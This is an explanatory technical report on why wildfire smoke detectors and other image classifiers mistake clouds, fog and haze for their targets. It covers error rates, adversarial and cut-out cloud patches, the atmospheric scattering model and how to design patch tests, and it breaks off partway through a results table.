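# Cloud-like patches and false alarms in image classifiers

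## What a cloud-like patch is and what counts as a false positive

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "smoke" or "no smoke". A cloud-like patch is a small region of a picture that shows cloud, fog or haze, or an imitation of them, and that may cause a classifier to detect something that is not there. The patch may be a real cloud that was in front of the camera, a cloud that a researcher pasted in to test the classifier, or a pattern that somebody computed to fool it. In the best-documented case, a classifier labels a small cloud in a wildfire camera's picture as smoke.

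California has a large network of such cameras called ALERTCalifornia, which the University of California, San Diego runs with the state fire agency Cal Fire and several utilities. When Rogers described it in *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires*, it had 1,211 cameras on peaks and hilltops. Each one takes twelve photographs every two minutes, day and night, or more than ten million a day across the network. Software alerts a dispatch centre when it detects smoke in them. Rogers reported that the software cannot always tell smoke from dust storms or clouds, and that its developers had to train it to ignore the steam from a geothermal field in Sonoma County.

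Suppose one of these cameras photographs a ridge on a clear morning. A small, low cloud sits on the ridge and there is no fire, but the software raises an alarm.

### From a picture to an alarm

Software can raise that alarm in two ways. The first is a classifier in the strict sense, which takes in the whole picture and returns a score for the label. *FIgLib & SmokeyNet* (Dewangan, Pande and colleagues, 2021) presents a smoke classifier, SmokeyNet, that outputs a single number between 0 and 1 for the whole picture. A number above 0.5 counts as smoke.

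A detector also has to find where the smoke is. It draws rectangular boxes around regions that may contain smoke and gives each box a confidence score. For an alarm system, somebody then has to reduce the list of boxes to one answer per picture. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, writes the standard rule as

s(I) = max c_j,

where c_j is the confidence of box j in image I. The system raises an alarm when s(I) is at least t, the confidence threshold. Say the detector puts one box around a rock face with a confidence of 0.12 and another around the cloud with 0.62 (the numbers are invented). The picture scores 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5 the cloud sets off an alarm, and with a threshold of 0.7 it doesn't. The 0.62 does not mean a 62 percent chance of smoke, since a detector's confidence scores are not calibrated probabilities, as Sandireddy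 points out. And a single box is enough. The cloud does not have to fill the picture or outscore anything else in it.

Published tests of detectors often also check whether a box is in the right place. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If two equal boxes are offset sideways by a quarter of their width, the IoU is 0.6. If they are offset by half their width, it falls to a third, which fails the common requirement of 0.5. The rule for the alarm itself does not use IoU. A detector can place its boxes rather badly and still be a good alarm, because a dispatcher who gets an alert for a smoky picture will look at the picture anyway.

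### The four outcomes

Each picture either contains smoke or does not, and the system either raises an alarm or stays silent.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Smoke in the picture** | True positive | False negative (miss) |
| **No smoke in the picture** | False positive (false alarm) | True negative |

"Positive" means only that the system reported its target. The cloud on the ridge produced a false positive.

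The table yields two error rates with different denominators. The false alarm rate is the share of smoke-free pictures that set off an alarm, FP/(FP + TN). The miss rate is the share of smoky pictures that do not, FN/(TP + FN). A system can do very well on one and badly on the other. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 224 camera frames, half of them with smoke. When given only a single frame, the models raised false alarms on at most 2.4 percent of the clear frames but missed between 36 and 49 percent of the smoky ones.

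People also use "false positive rate" for the share of alarms that are false, FP/(FP + TP). This is a different quantity and can be far larger, because nearly all pictures from a camera network contain no smoke. Readers of a published test should check which denominator it uses.

Counting by whole pictures can also hide mistakes. Suppose a real plume rises behind a ridge, and the detector boxes a cloud and misses the plume. The picture counts as a true positive because it contains smoke and the system raised an alarm. To count false alarms cleanly, a tester needs pictures known to contain no smoke. Several of the false alarms that Sandireddy examined came from fixed hillside cameras where the detector had marked a small spot near the horizon, and he could not tell whether some of those spots were distant smoke that nobody had labelled.

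### The adversarial patch

The word "patch" comes from research on deliberate attacks. An adversarial patch is a small image region that someone inserts to make a model give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, a survey by Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), credits the first trained patch to *Adversarial Patch*, by Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017). Brown's team photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, a widely used classifier, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97 percent confidence. When they placed a printed sticker of the patch on the table, VGG16's label changed to "toaster", with 99 percent confidence.

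They computed the sticker as follows. Let p be the patch, x a picture and ŷ the label that the attacker wants. An operator A(p, x, l, t) rescales or rotates the patch by a transformation t and puts it into the picture at location l, covering whatever was there. The attacker looks for the patch

p̂ = arg max_p E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ],

where E stands for the average over random pictures, locations and transformations. In practice this is a loop. The computer pastes the current patch into a random picture at a random place, size and angle, and reads off how strongly the classifier favours "toaster". It works out in which direction each pixel of the patch would have to change to push that number up, changes the pixels a little, and starts again with other pictures. Since the average runs over many backgrounds, the finished patch also works in scenes that the attacker has never seen.

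For comparison, Brown and colleagues pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster, which fooled the classifiers far less often than the tuned patches did, so most of the effect came from the tuning.

A cloud-like patch typically works instead by looking like something that belongs in the scene, and it can work without anyone having adjusted any pixels. An untuned cloud may do more harm than the toaster picture's weak results suggest, because the two situations differ. The classifiers in the toaster experiment had to choose one label for a picture with several things in it, and Brown and colleagues believe that their patch succeeds by being more salient than any real object. In a smoke detector with the maximum rule, an ordinary cloud doesn't have to compete with other objects and needs only one box above the threshold to cause a false alarm.

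Brown and colleagues also made camouflaged patches by keeping every colour value of the patch within ε of a chosen starting image (‖p − p_orig‖∞ < ε). If the starting image is a picture of a cloud, the result is a tuned patch that still looks like a cloud. Sharma and colleagues report that most efforts to make patches less conspicuous have made them less effective, though the tie-dye disguise that Brown and colleagues tried kept much of its effectiveness.

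### Real clouds, cut-outs and optimised patterns

Discussions of "cloud attacks" often run together three things that call for different tests and different remedies.

The first is a real cloud in an unaltered picture, where nobody is trying to make the classifier fail. When Sandireddy ran a compact detector on the test pictures of D-Fire, a public collection of fire and smoke images, the smoke-free pictures with the highest scores included a forest in fog and clouds over mountains. Dewangan and colleagues found that SmokeyNet handled many clouds well but made systematic errors on low-altitude ones. *Generative AI for Enhanced Wildfire Detection* (2025) includes difficult examples from ALERTCalifornia in which smog, haze and cloud merge with the smoke plume.

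A cut-out patch is a piece of an ordinary cloud picture that a tester pastes into another picture. Ide and Yang (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-Based Wildfire Prediction Models*, took a picture of an everyday cumulus cloud from the internet, reduced it to 25 by 25 pixels and inserted it into camera frames at one grid position after another. They chose a cloud because clouds were the most common subject of false positives in earlier work. They tried different configurations before settling on that size and full brightness, but they did not tune the pixels against a detector. Despite the word "adversarial" in the paper's title, the test needs no adversary and no access to the model's internals.

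An optimised pattern needs a tuning procedure and usually an adversary. The clearest examples come from satellite imagery. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) start from Perlin noise, a computer-graphics method for generating smooth random textures, and layer it at several scales until it resembles fog. They blend the fog into a satellite picture, compute how the classifier's error depends on the fog, and adjust the fog step by step until the label changes. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) describes a black-box version, in which the attacker sees only the classifier's answers and searches for artificial cloud settings that make them wrong. Both methods blend the cloud or fog into the picture as a mask, so "patch" is a loose word for it.

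Real clouds in ordinary footage show how often a system will raise false alarms in use. Cloud cut-outs pasted into a picture show whether a cloud of a given size and position can change the classifier's answer when the rest of the picture stays the same. They don't show how often this will happen in use, because the clouds are placed on a grid rather than where they would naturally appear. Success with an optimised pattern shows that a determined attacker could find a cloud-like pattern that works, but it is poor evidence about ordinary clouds.

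### Which error the cloud causes

A cloud reported as smoke is a false alarm. Cloud and haze can also cause the opposite error, a miss, by covering the smoke or making it too faint to pick out. One of the smoky pictures that Sandireddy's detector missed showed a faint plume in haze. The detector produced no box for it even at a confidence of 0.001, so lowering the threshold cannot recover a picture like this.

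In satellite imagery, the typical error is a change of label. The classifiers that Zhuang and colleagues attacked assign every picture to a scene category. Fog that moves a picture from one category to another causes an error, but not a false alarm, because these classifiers have no "nothing here" answer. Success rates from such experiments therefore shouldn't be compared with false alarm rates.

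Finally, cloud may be the label the attacker wants. Some satellites carry a cloud detector and send down only the clear pictures, to save bandwidth. In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, Du, Law and colleagues (2021) rebuilt a detector of this kind. They then adapted the method of Brown and colleagues to compute a pattern of exterior paints that makes the detector label a cloudless scene "cloudy". They designed the pattern to be painted on the ground but did not test it that way. This error counts as a false positive, since the detector reports cloud where there is none. Its consequence looks more like that of a miss, because the satellite discards a good picture and nobody on the ground sees it.

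This report is mainly about false alarms, in which a classifier detects smoke or some other target where there is only cloud. It discusses other errors where a remedy for false alarms makes them worse, or where a published result mixes them with false alarms.

### Who pays for a false alarm

A false alarm first burdens the people who check it. In March 2026, software flagged what looked like smoke on a camera in Arizona's Coconino National Forest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection* (2026), human analysts confirmed that it was not cloud or dust before alerting the state's forest service and its largest electric utility. The alarm was genuine, and crews stopped the fire before it grew past seven acres. If it had been a cloud, the analysts would have done the same check for nothing. Patrick Roberts, a researcher at RAND, told the Associated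 Press, whose reporters wrote the article, that false alarms can drain time and attention.

Phillip SeLegue, Cal Fire's staff chief of intelligence, told the Santa Barbara Independent for *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early* that alerts go to duty officers and staff in all 21 emergency command centres, and that trained personnel review every one. With this review, false alarms mostly take up the time of command centre staff, but they may still affect fire crews. SeLegue told Tracy (2026), in *How satellites and AI cameras are detecting wildfires*, that when a detection arrives "we're already starting the process of sending resources to it". If dispatch begins before the check is finished, a convincing cloud can send out crews and engines. Pano AI, which sells camera systems to utilities and fire agencies, also has a person review each alert. Its chief executive told KBIA, in *AI is watching for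 wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026), that false alarms are the last thing anyone wants while fighting active blazes.

The effect of false alarms on trust is harder to measure. Dewangan and colleagues wanted few false alarms because frequent ones "undermine trust in the system", a plausible premise that they did not test. They also describe a field test of an earlier smoke classifier, which its developers ran on 65 cameras in Southern California for nine days in October 2019. Even after the developers suppressed repeated detections within the same hour, only 21 percent of the notifications showed smoke from a real fire. An analyst on that network would have opened about four false alerts for every real one, and after a week might well have opened the next one more slowly. Dewangan and colleagues call the remaining 79 percent a "false positive rate", but it is the share of alarms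 that were false. The share of smoke-free pictures that set off an alarm may have been tiny. The developers did not report how many fires the system missed. The test is seven years old and is weak evidence of how often today's networks are wrong, but it illustrates the burden that false alarms place on the people who answer them.

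## Why classifiers confuse clouds and haze with what they are looking for

A classifier can mistake a cloud on a ridge for smoke for several reasons, which usually act together. Smoke and cloud send similar light to the camera. The plumes that matter most are small and faint, the training pictures seldom show clouds without smoke, and networks pick up local patterns and coincidences that a person would ignore. A single picture also shows no movement. Pictures of smoke and cloud provide direct evidence that the two look alike. Most of the other reasons are inferred from evidence about other tasks or about missed smoke, not false alarms.

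### Different veils, same pixel

Computer vision researchers describe haze with the atmospheric scattering model. For each pixel,

I = J·t + A·(1 − t).

Here I is the brightness the camera records, and J is the brightness the same pixel would have in clear air. The transmission t is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera, from 0 to 1. A is the airlight, the brightness of the haze itself where it is too thick to see through. *AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) computes the transmission as t = exp(−βd), where d is the distance to the scene and β measures how strongly the air scatters light.

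Take a dark slope with J = 0.2 behind haze with A = 0.9 and t = 0.6. The camera records 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.48, a middling grey. Slightly greyer smoke and slightly whiter cloud can produce exactly the same value (the figures for them are invented):

| Veil | J | A | t | J·t | A·(1 − t) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.360 | 0.48 |
| Thin smoke | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.088 | 0.392 | 0.48 |
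| Thin cloud | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.130 | 0.350 | 0.48 |

The camera measures only the last column, so there is one equation for three unknowns. Distance adds to the ambiguity, because a transmission of 0.6 means βd = 0.51, which could come from either ten kilometres of light haze or a hundred metres of dense plume. Colour doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because each colour channel adds its own J and A.

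Neighbouring pixels help more. Two points on the slope with clear-air values of 0.2 and 0.3 differ by 0.1 on a clear day, but only by 0.1·t behind a veil, which is 0.06 for the haze in the table and 0.044 for the smoke. Somebody who knows the slope in clear weather could therefore work out t. They still wouldn't know what the veil consists of. For that they need its outline, its texture, its position or its movement. (The model also leaves out the light that smoke absorbs, so a dark brown plume should be easier to tell from cloud than a white one.)

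Uniform haze rarely fools classifiers that are looking for something unlike haze. Gao and colleagues added computed haze to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures in 1,000 categories, and tried to change the labels that four classifiers gave them. With uniform haze, which has a single value of A and of β across the picture, they succeeded on 3 to 9 percent of the pictures. When they could vary the haze smoothly from place to place, they succeeded on more than 96 percent. A smoke classifier is more vulnerable to uniform haze because smoke also veils the scene, whereas a dog or a toaster looks nothing like haze.

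The classifier in *Uncertainty-Aware Wildfire Smoke Density Classification from Satellite Imagery* (Chodavarapu, 2026) sorts satellite pictures into light, moderate and heavy smoke. It was right on 91.1 percent of the ordinary test pictures but only about 44 percent of those with cloud contamination, where its wrong answers were consistently "heavy smoke". It was also more confident on the cloudy pictures. Its score for lack of evidence averaged 0.074 on clean pictures, 0.032 with mild cloud and 0.043 with strong cloud, so a system that refers uncertain pictures to an analyst would not have referred the cloudy ones.

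Chodavarapu attributes the confusion to thick cloud and dense smoke being indistinguishable in the input. The classifier receives red, green and blue channels, plus a fourth that is a weighted sum of those three and so adds no new measurement. The result is striking but partly specific to this classifier. It has no "cloud" category, so it has to label every cloudy picture as some grade of smoke. Chodavarapu also acknowledges that he computed the training labels from the same colours that the network receives. The network may therefore have learned little more than a colour formula, which could easily mistake white cloud for smoke.

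Classifiers can also mistake smoke for cloud. *Harnessing Self-Supervised Deep Learning and Geostationary Remote Sensing* (2025), which maps smoke from satellite data, reports that its algorithm does this with thick smoke because both are bright and opaque. In ground-level images, the foggy forest and the mountain clouds among Sandireddy's highest-scoring false alarms fit the same explanation.

A tester can check a model for this weakness by using the equation to draw a veil over a small region of smoke-free frames, lowering t in steps from 1 and trying several values of A. If the alarm goes off at about the same t for white veils as for grey ones, the model is probably responding to any veil. The tester can also show the same single frames to people. If people do no better than the model, the missing information may not be in the frame, in which case retraining on single frames will not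 supply it.

### Small plumes in shrunken pictures

Early smoke covers very little of a camera's view. In *SmokeBench*, Qi, Li and Barnes (2025) sorted 5,046 smoky camera frames into five equal groups by the area of the box around the smoke, and asked six general-purpose AI models whether each frame contained smoke. GPT-4o found the smoke in 53 percent of frames in the smallest group and 93 percent in the largest. Gemini 2.5 Pro found it in 44 and 88 percent.

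Qi and colleagues also sorted the frames by the contrast between smoke and background. They concluded that contrast matters little, with gains of often only 0.03 to 0.05, but their results look less clear-cut, because four of the six models gained between 0.09 and 0.20 from the lowest contrast group to the highest. Size still mattered more for every model, with gains of 0.23 to 0.59. Newer models have the same trouble with young plumes. In *AI4Fire*, six models judging single frames were right on only 25 to 50 percent of the frames taken in the first ten minutes after the smoke became visible.

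Many systems then shrink the image, which makes a small plume even smaller. The largest box in Qi and colleagues' smallest group covers 4,356 pixels, the area of a 66-by-66 square. If the software shrinks a frame from 3,072 pixels wide to 640, a common input size for detectors, that square becomes about 14 by 14 pixels. Shrinking typically blends neighbouring pixels, so a fine pattern that alternates between 0.40 and 0.56 becomes a flat 0.48, the same grey as the haze in the worked example. This can erase the curl at the edge of a plume and the streaks inside it, which are among the few features that might have distinguished it from a scrap of cloud.

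These experiments measured missed smoke, so the link to false alarms is an inference. A detector that must catch smoke only 14 pixels wide has to respond to very little visual evidence, and a distant cloud can provide that much. The small spots near the horizon that Sandireddy could not identify are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

Some developers cut images into squares instead of shrinking them. *A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection* (2026) uses overlapping squares of 224 by 224 pixels to preserve local detail. However, a square may show a pale wisp without the ridge or cloud bank that would explain it. A tester can check whether shrinking causes a model's false alarms by running the model on the same cloudy frames, both shrunk and cut into squares. A frame cut into 50 squares gives the model 50 chances to raise an alarm, so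 the tester should first set the alarm threshold for each method so that both have the same miss rate.

### Too few clouds without smoke

A network learns by adjusting itself to reduce its errors on the training pictures, so a mistake that adds almost nothing to the total error tends to persist. Ide and Yang trained their two detectors on 2,704 pictures from the NEMO collection. Roughly 90 percent of the pictures contain smoke, which leaves about 270 without. If, hypothetically, one in ten of those showed a low cloud, a detector that treated any soft pale patch as smoke would raise a false alarm on about 27 pictures, or one percent of the training set.

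Detectors have a partial safeguard because they also learn from the parts of a smoky picture outside the boxes. A cloud beside a plume therefore serves as an example of something that is not smoke. But the frames in NEMO were cropped and zoomed in on the smoke, which probably removed much of the sky.

A dataset can contain many images but little variety. Ide and Yang describe an earlier detector whose developers had many frames but only 12 scenes. *AusSmoke meets MultiNatSmoke* (2026) lists small size, a shortage of real images and limited geographic diversity as the weaknesses of existing smoke datasets. A model trained on images of the hills of Southern California may have had no examples of fog in an Australian valley. *A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection* addresses the gap with a separate class of 6,200 images of fog and "waterdogs", which are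 natural wisps shaped like smoke.

A dataset's composition can show that the conditions for this mistake exist, but not that they cause it. Showing the cause requires retraining the same model with more smoke-free pictures and changing nothing else. Ide and Yang report that the makers of NEMO lowered its false alarm rate by adding such pictures, which supports the explanation. If a tester cannot retrain the model, a rougher check is to count the cloudy, smoke-free pictures in its training data by type and place, and see whether false alarms are more frequent for the missing types.

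### Texture, local shape and coincidence

In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues reported that standard image networks recognise objects more by surface texture than by shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. Software repaints a picture of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the surface of a clock. The tester counts how often the model's answer matches the shape (n_s) and how often it matches the texture (n_t), then computes the texture preference, n_t/(n_s + n_t). This is 0.77 for ResNet-50, a widely used network, whereas people mostly choose the shape.

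Several recent experiments have weakened the general claim that classifiers have this "texture bias". Where the bias does exist, it could explain the false alarm caused by the cloud on the ridge, because a patch with a smoke-like texture would be enough to trigger the classifier, whatever the patch's outline.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that a forced choice between two cues shows which one stands out more but is weak evidence of which one the network needs. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. They suppressed texture by smoothing away fine detail while keeping the edges, and shape by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A coarse grid destroys the overall outline, and a finer one also breaks up the parts, which disrupts local shape. ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy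 without texture and 83 percent without the overall outline, but only 28 percent without local shape. In the same test, people kept 76 percent, a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62 percent, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer network, kept 65 percent. The researchers had picked mostly images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so the figures may not carry over to harder pictures.

Kim and colleagues criticized both the repainted pictures and the scoring. When standard networks could choose from all the labels, they named the shape in only 4 percent of the pictures and the texture in 21 percent. The original test counts only a preselected set of labels, which raises the figures to 20 and 30 percent but can credit a network with an answer that was not its first choice. With 6,000 new pictures that show shape and texture more cleanly, ResNet-50's texture preference fell to 0.49, which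 is no preference. Newer models from the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families preferred shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the conflicting texture from the background changes the older score, even though the object's shape stays the same.

Reliance on local shape is a better-supported explanation for confusion with clouds than texture bias, and it would do just as much harm. Smoke has no fixed outline, and through a small window the soft, ragged edge of a plume looks much like the edge of a cloud. None of these experiments used smoke classifiers, so the application to clouds remains an inference. Texture may matter more in satellite pictures, where Burgert and colleagues found that models relied on it more strongly. Their shuffling test could also be used on a cloudy picture that sets off a false alarm,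 shuffling it on a coarse grid and then on a fine one to see when the alarm stops. If the alarm continues after the coarse shuffle, it depended little on the arrangement of the scene.

Networks can also rely on something that merely accompanies the label in the training data, which researchers call shortcut learning. If most smoke in the training pictures is white and near a ridge line, a network can learn to look for those features and then mistake a cloud that has them for smoke. Ide and Yang saw hints of this when they added noise to the pictures and one of their detectors tended to report only smoke with a definite white colour. They also suggest that the detectors over-focus on the middle band of the picture because annotators marked most smoke there. That explanation is incomplete, because the annotations they mapped belong to the test pictures, which were not used to train the detectors.

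*AI4Fire* gives a cleaner demonstration, although it uses a simple comparison program instead of a trained network. The program measured how much a frame differed from an earlier, smoke-free frame of the same view, and it classified 73 percent of the frames correctly. But the smoky frames were taken at least 44 minutes after the earlier frame and the clear ones at most 30 minutes after, so the program could score well just by measuring changes in the light. When the researchers made the time gaps equal, its accuracy on the same frames fell to 54 percent, close to guessing. A tester who suspects a shortcut can likewise match the smoky and smoke-free pictures on the suspected cue and see how much performance drops.

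### Pasting one natural picture into another

Classifiers can learn associations so odd that pasting one object into an image makes them report another that looks nothing like it. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) gave a ResNet-50 a photograph of a bee, which it labelled "bee" with 55 percent confidence. When they pasted in an ordinary picture of a traffic light, the network labelled the image "fly" with 97 percent confidence.

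To find the traffic light, Casper and colleagues first had a computer tune patches that made the network label bees as flies, using an image generator so that the patches would contain recognisable features. The patches showed coloured circles. The researchers guessed that the circles caused the wrong label, so they looked for natural objects with coloured circles and pasted those into the pictures. The finished picture contains no tuned noise, but tuned patches guided the choice of object.

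The experiment shows only that such attacks can work, and Casper and colleagues describe their evaluation as a proof of concept. They tried up to ten natural pictures for most of their attacks and show the six strongest results out of 50 source images. An ordinary picture chosen without such guidance usually has very little effect. When they pasted in natural pictures of the target class itself, the network's average confidence in that class was only 0.0024.

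The cloud cut-out is a more obvious choice than the traffic light because it looks like smoke to people too, so a tester can think of it without probing the network. The copy/paste results are still relevant because they show that a network can combine an inserted object with the rest of the scene. The traffic light produced "fly" in a picture that already contained a bee. A cloud over a forested ridge might likewise score higher than the same cloud over a car park. A tester can check this by pasting one cloud into several kinds of scene at the same size and brightness.

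### Where smoke classifiers look

Heat maps seem the natural way to find out what set off an alarm. The usual method, Grad-CAM, traces the score back to the last layers of the network that still preserve positions in the picture, and colours the regions that raised the score most. Several studies of smoke detection have used Grad-CAM or a similar method.

*Project RISE* (2020) presents such maps for a classifier of industrial smoke in video, including scenes where smoke and steam occur together. All the published examples are correct detections, so they don't show what happens when steam alone sets off an alarm. In *Two-Stage Framework for Efficient UAV-Based Wildfire Video Analysis* (2025), a standard detector, YOLOv8, responded to the flames in a drone picture but also to much of the surrounding sky and vegetation. Adding a module that reweights the network's internal features confined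 the response almost entirely to the flames. This suggests that background can contribute to a detector's score, but the comparison covers fire and smoke scenes and includes no example of a cloud mistaken for either.

In *WISE* (2026), Grad-CAM maps of the smoke classifier tended to cover only the most distinctive parts of a plume, so a cold region on the map may still have affected the classification. The smoke-mapping model trained with the classifier's help had difficulty with very diffuse smoke over bright backgrounds. This roughly matches the scattering model's prediction that smoke hardly changes a pixel when J is already close to A.

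Even a perfect heat map shows only where the network responded, not which feature it responded to. A hot spot on a cloud could be a response to the cloud's colour, its edge or its position above a ridge. A tester can learn more by painting over the suspected cloud with the surrounding sky and checking whether the alarm stops, then restoring the cloud and changing only its colour, then only its sharpness. The tester can also paste a cloud into a clear picture and check whether it sets off an alarm. None of the heat-map studies described here made these changes to a cloud that had set off a false alarm.

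### What a single frame leaves out

A smoke plume stays attached to its source and grows from it, while a low cloud usually drifts along the slope or dissolves. A single frame doesn't show this difference. Even in a sequence of frames, movement can be hard to see because smoke from a young fire spreads slowly, as *Generative AI for Enhanced Wildfire Detection* notes.

The most direct evidence on clouds comes from a smoke-detection system that Jeong and colleagues developed and Ide and Yang describe. The system passes each suspicious region through a second network that tracks it over several frames. Ide and Yang accept that this helped to separate smoke from cloud, but doubt that its 12 scenes are enough to show how well it would work elsewhere.

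In a simpler test, *AI4Fire* gave its six models one earlier frame from the same camera, taken 10, 20 or 30 minutes before. With the time gaps matched and the printed clock times masked, the models found an additional 6.3 percent of the smoky frames. False alarms rose by 1.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. This is weak evidence against movement as a cue, because the models raised almost no false alarms on single frames, which left hardly any to remove. The researchers also chose the clear frames by time, not for their clouds. And two pictures ten minutes apart show change more than movement, since a drifting cloud may have left the view.

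A tester can show a model that takes in a sequence cloudy frames in the right order, then in a random order, and then a single frame repeated for the whole sequence. If the false alarm rate stays the same in all three cases, the model is treating the sequence as separate still pictures.

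## Choosing the test patches: cloud cut-outs, optimised patterns and controls

Before pasting a cloud into a picture, a tester has to choose its size, brightness, edges and position. These can all affect whether the cloud triggers a false alarm, so two testers using different clouds can reach opposite verdicts on the same model. The choices also limit what the tester can conclude from the result.

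### Cut-out or optimised pattern

The main choice is between a cut-out and an optimised pattern. With cut-outs, the tester can estimate how a model treats a plausible object, and can paste the same clouds into the same frames for every model under comparison. Someone who knows the area can also judge from the pictures whether such a cloud could occur there. However, a low alarm rate is evidence only about clouds like the ones tested.

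An optimised pattern comes from a search for the worst case. If the search fails, the tester learns little, because a better search might have succeeded. Optimised patterns also make models hard to compare, since each model usually gets its own pattern and the result partly reflects how well each search went.

A model that copes well with ordinary fog may still be easy to attack. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, ranked satellite-image classifiers in simulated fog and under several optimised attacks. For each of the six attacks they could rank, only one or two of the top five models were also in the top five in fog. Among detectors, YOLOv5 ranked first in fog but outside the top five when the researchers placed adversarial patches beside the objects. The attacks on the classifiers used computed noise,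 not clouds, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that testers should not substitute one kind of test for the other.

Computer-generated clouds that nobody has tuned are a useful middle option. The tester can make an unlimited number of them and knows exactly how opaque each one is at every pixel. Their weakness is that they may look unrealistic, depending on the generator.

Cut-outs are the better starting point for a wildfire camera that nobody is trying to fool. Optimised patterns are worth the effort where somebody would gain from a false alarm and could alter the pictures or the scene. The tester should choose the clouds before running the model. A tester who tries 50 cut-outs and keeps the six that set off the most alarms has carried out a crude optimisation, and the result is then only weak evidence about ordinary clouds.

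### Size, opacity and brightness

The relevant patch size is its size in the image the model receives. If the software shrinks a frame from 3,072 pixels wide to 640, a cut-out 100 pixels wide arrives as about 21 pixels. A test at one size supports a conclusion about that size only, so finding the size at which alarms begin requires a series of sizes. A sensible range is the sizes of plume that the system has to catch.

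The satellite experiment by Du and colleagues, in which a painted pattern makes a detector report cloud over clear ground, shows how much size and shape can matter. A single patch of 100 by 100 pixels caused a false report in 81 percent of the test scenes. Four patches of 50 by 50 pixels, with the same total area, did so in 38 percent of scenes when they were close together and 13 percent when they were far apart. These patches were optimised, so the figures do not apply to cut-outs, but they suggest that total area is a poor description of a test and that one cloud and several scattered wisps should count as separate conditions.

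Opacity determines how much of the scene shows through. With an opacity of α, each pixel becomes

new pixel = α × cloud + (1 − α) × scene,

which is the scattering model with t = 1 − α. An opaque cloud is simple to paste and easy for others to reproduce. But it also hides whatever was behind it, so a change in the score may come from the missing trees and not from the cloud. A half-transparent cloud looks more like fog or young smoke, which makes it the more relevant test for early detection. As with the drawn veils described earlier, it is worth testing several opacities.

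The effect of a patch's brightness depends on the background. Suppose a cloud has a brightness of 0.9 and an opacity of 0.5. Over a dark slope with a brightness of 0.2, it produces 0.55, which is 0.35 brighter than the surroundings. Over a pale sky of 0.7, it produces 0.80, which is only 0.10 brighter. The tester should therefore record the patch's contrast with the background as well as its brightness.

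Ide and Yang used patches at full brightness, which makes the test simple and repeatable, but a cloud as white as at noon is implausible in an image taken at dusk. To estimate how a model behaves in ordinary use, the tester should match the patch to real clouds photographed by the same camera at a similar time of day.

### Position, edges and the number of clouds

A tester can place clouds on a regular grid, only where clouds naturally form, or wherever they do the most harm. A grid covers the picture evenly and shows which regions are sensitive, but it also puts clouds in the foreground and in front of tree trunks. Natural positions, such as valleys and ridge lines, give a better estimate of how the model would treat clouds in real footage, but someone has to mark them. Searching for the most harmful position makes the test a worst-case one, even with an ordinary cut-out.

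The false-alarm rate averaged over all positions can be much lower than the rate at the worst position in each frame. If a model had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm at each of 200 positions, and the positions were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 87 percent of frames (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Neighbouring positions are not independent, so the real gap is usually smaller. Even so, a published figure means little unless it is clear whether it counts placements or frames.

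A rectangular patch cut from another photo's sky has straight borders, which real clouds don't have. The usual solution is to cut along the cloud's outline and lower the opacity gradually towards the edge, but too much softening shrinks the cloud. If a patch 25 pixels square fades out over five pixels on every side, only the central 15 by 15 pixels, or 36 percent of the area, keep their full opacity. The cut-out may also be sharper or less grainy than the frame around it, so the tester should match those properties. Even careful blending cannot guarantee that the join won't affect the model's output, which is one reason for the controls described below.

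The number of different clouds matters more than the number of placements. A thousand placements of one cloud are a thorough test of that cloud, but they say little about clouds in general. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for samples that come in groups like this. If each cloud appears m times in a total of n placements, the test carries roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

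independent placements. Here ρ measures how alike the results for the same cloud are, from 0 if they are no more alike than results for different clouds to 1 if they are identical. Take a ρ of 0.2, an invented value. A thousand placements of a single cloud are then worth about five independent ones, and ten placements each of 100 clouds are worth about 357. A test with a single cloud cannot even estimate ρ. Ide and Yang's one cumulus cloud is therefore better suited to comparing two models than to predicting how often either would confuse real clouds with smoke. Repeated use of the same frames causes the same problem, so a good test varies the scenes as well as the clouds.

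### What optimised haze, cloud and fog have done

In four experiments, a computer tuned the weather effects in a picture. Only one used a patch, and it was the only one that measured false alarms. The other three covered the whole picture and counted a change in the classifier's label as a success.

| Experiment | What it altered | Error | Data and models | Success against the attacked model | Transfer to unseen models |
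|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2021 | Whole image, haze | Changed label | ImageNet and NIPS 2017 photographs; four networks | 96–100% | 20–61% |
| Du and colleagues, 2021 | Patch, 3.8% of the image | False alarm: clear ground reported as cloud | 400 satellite test scenes; one detector | 63–97% | Not measured |
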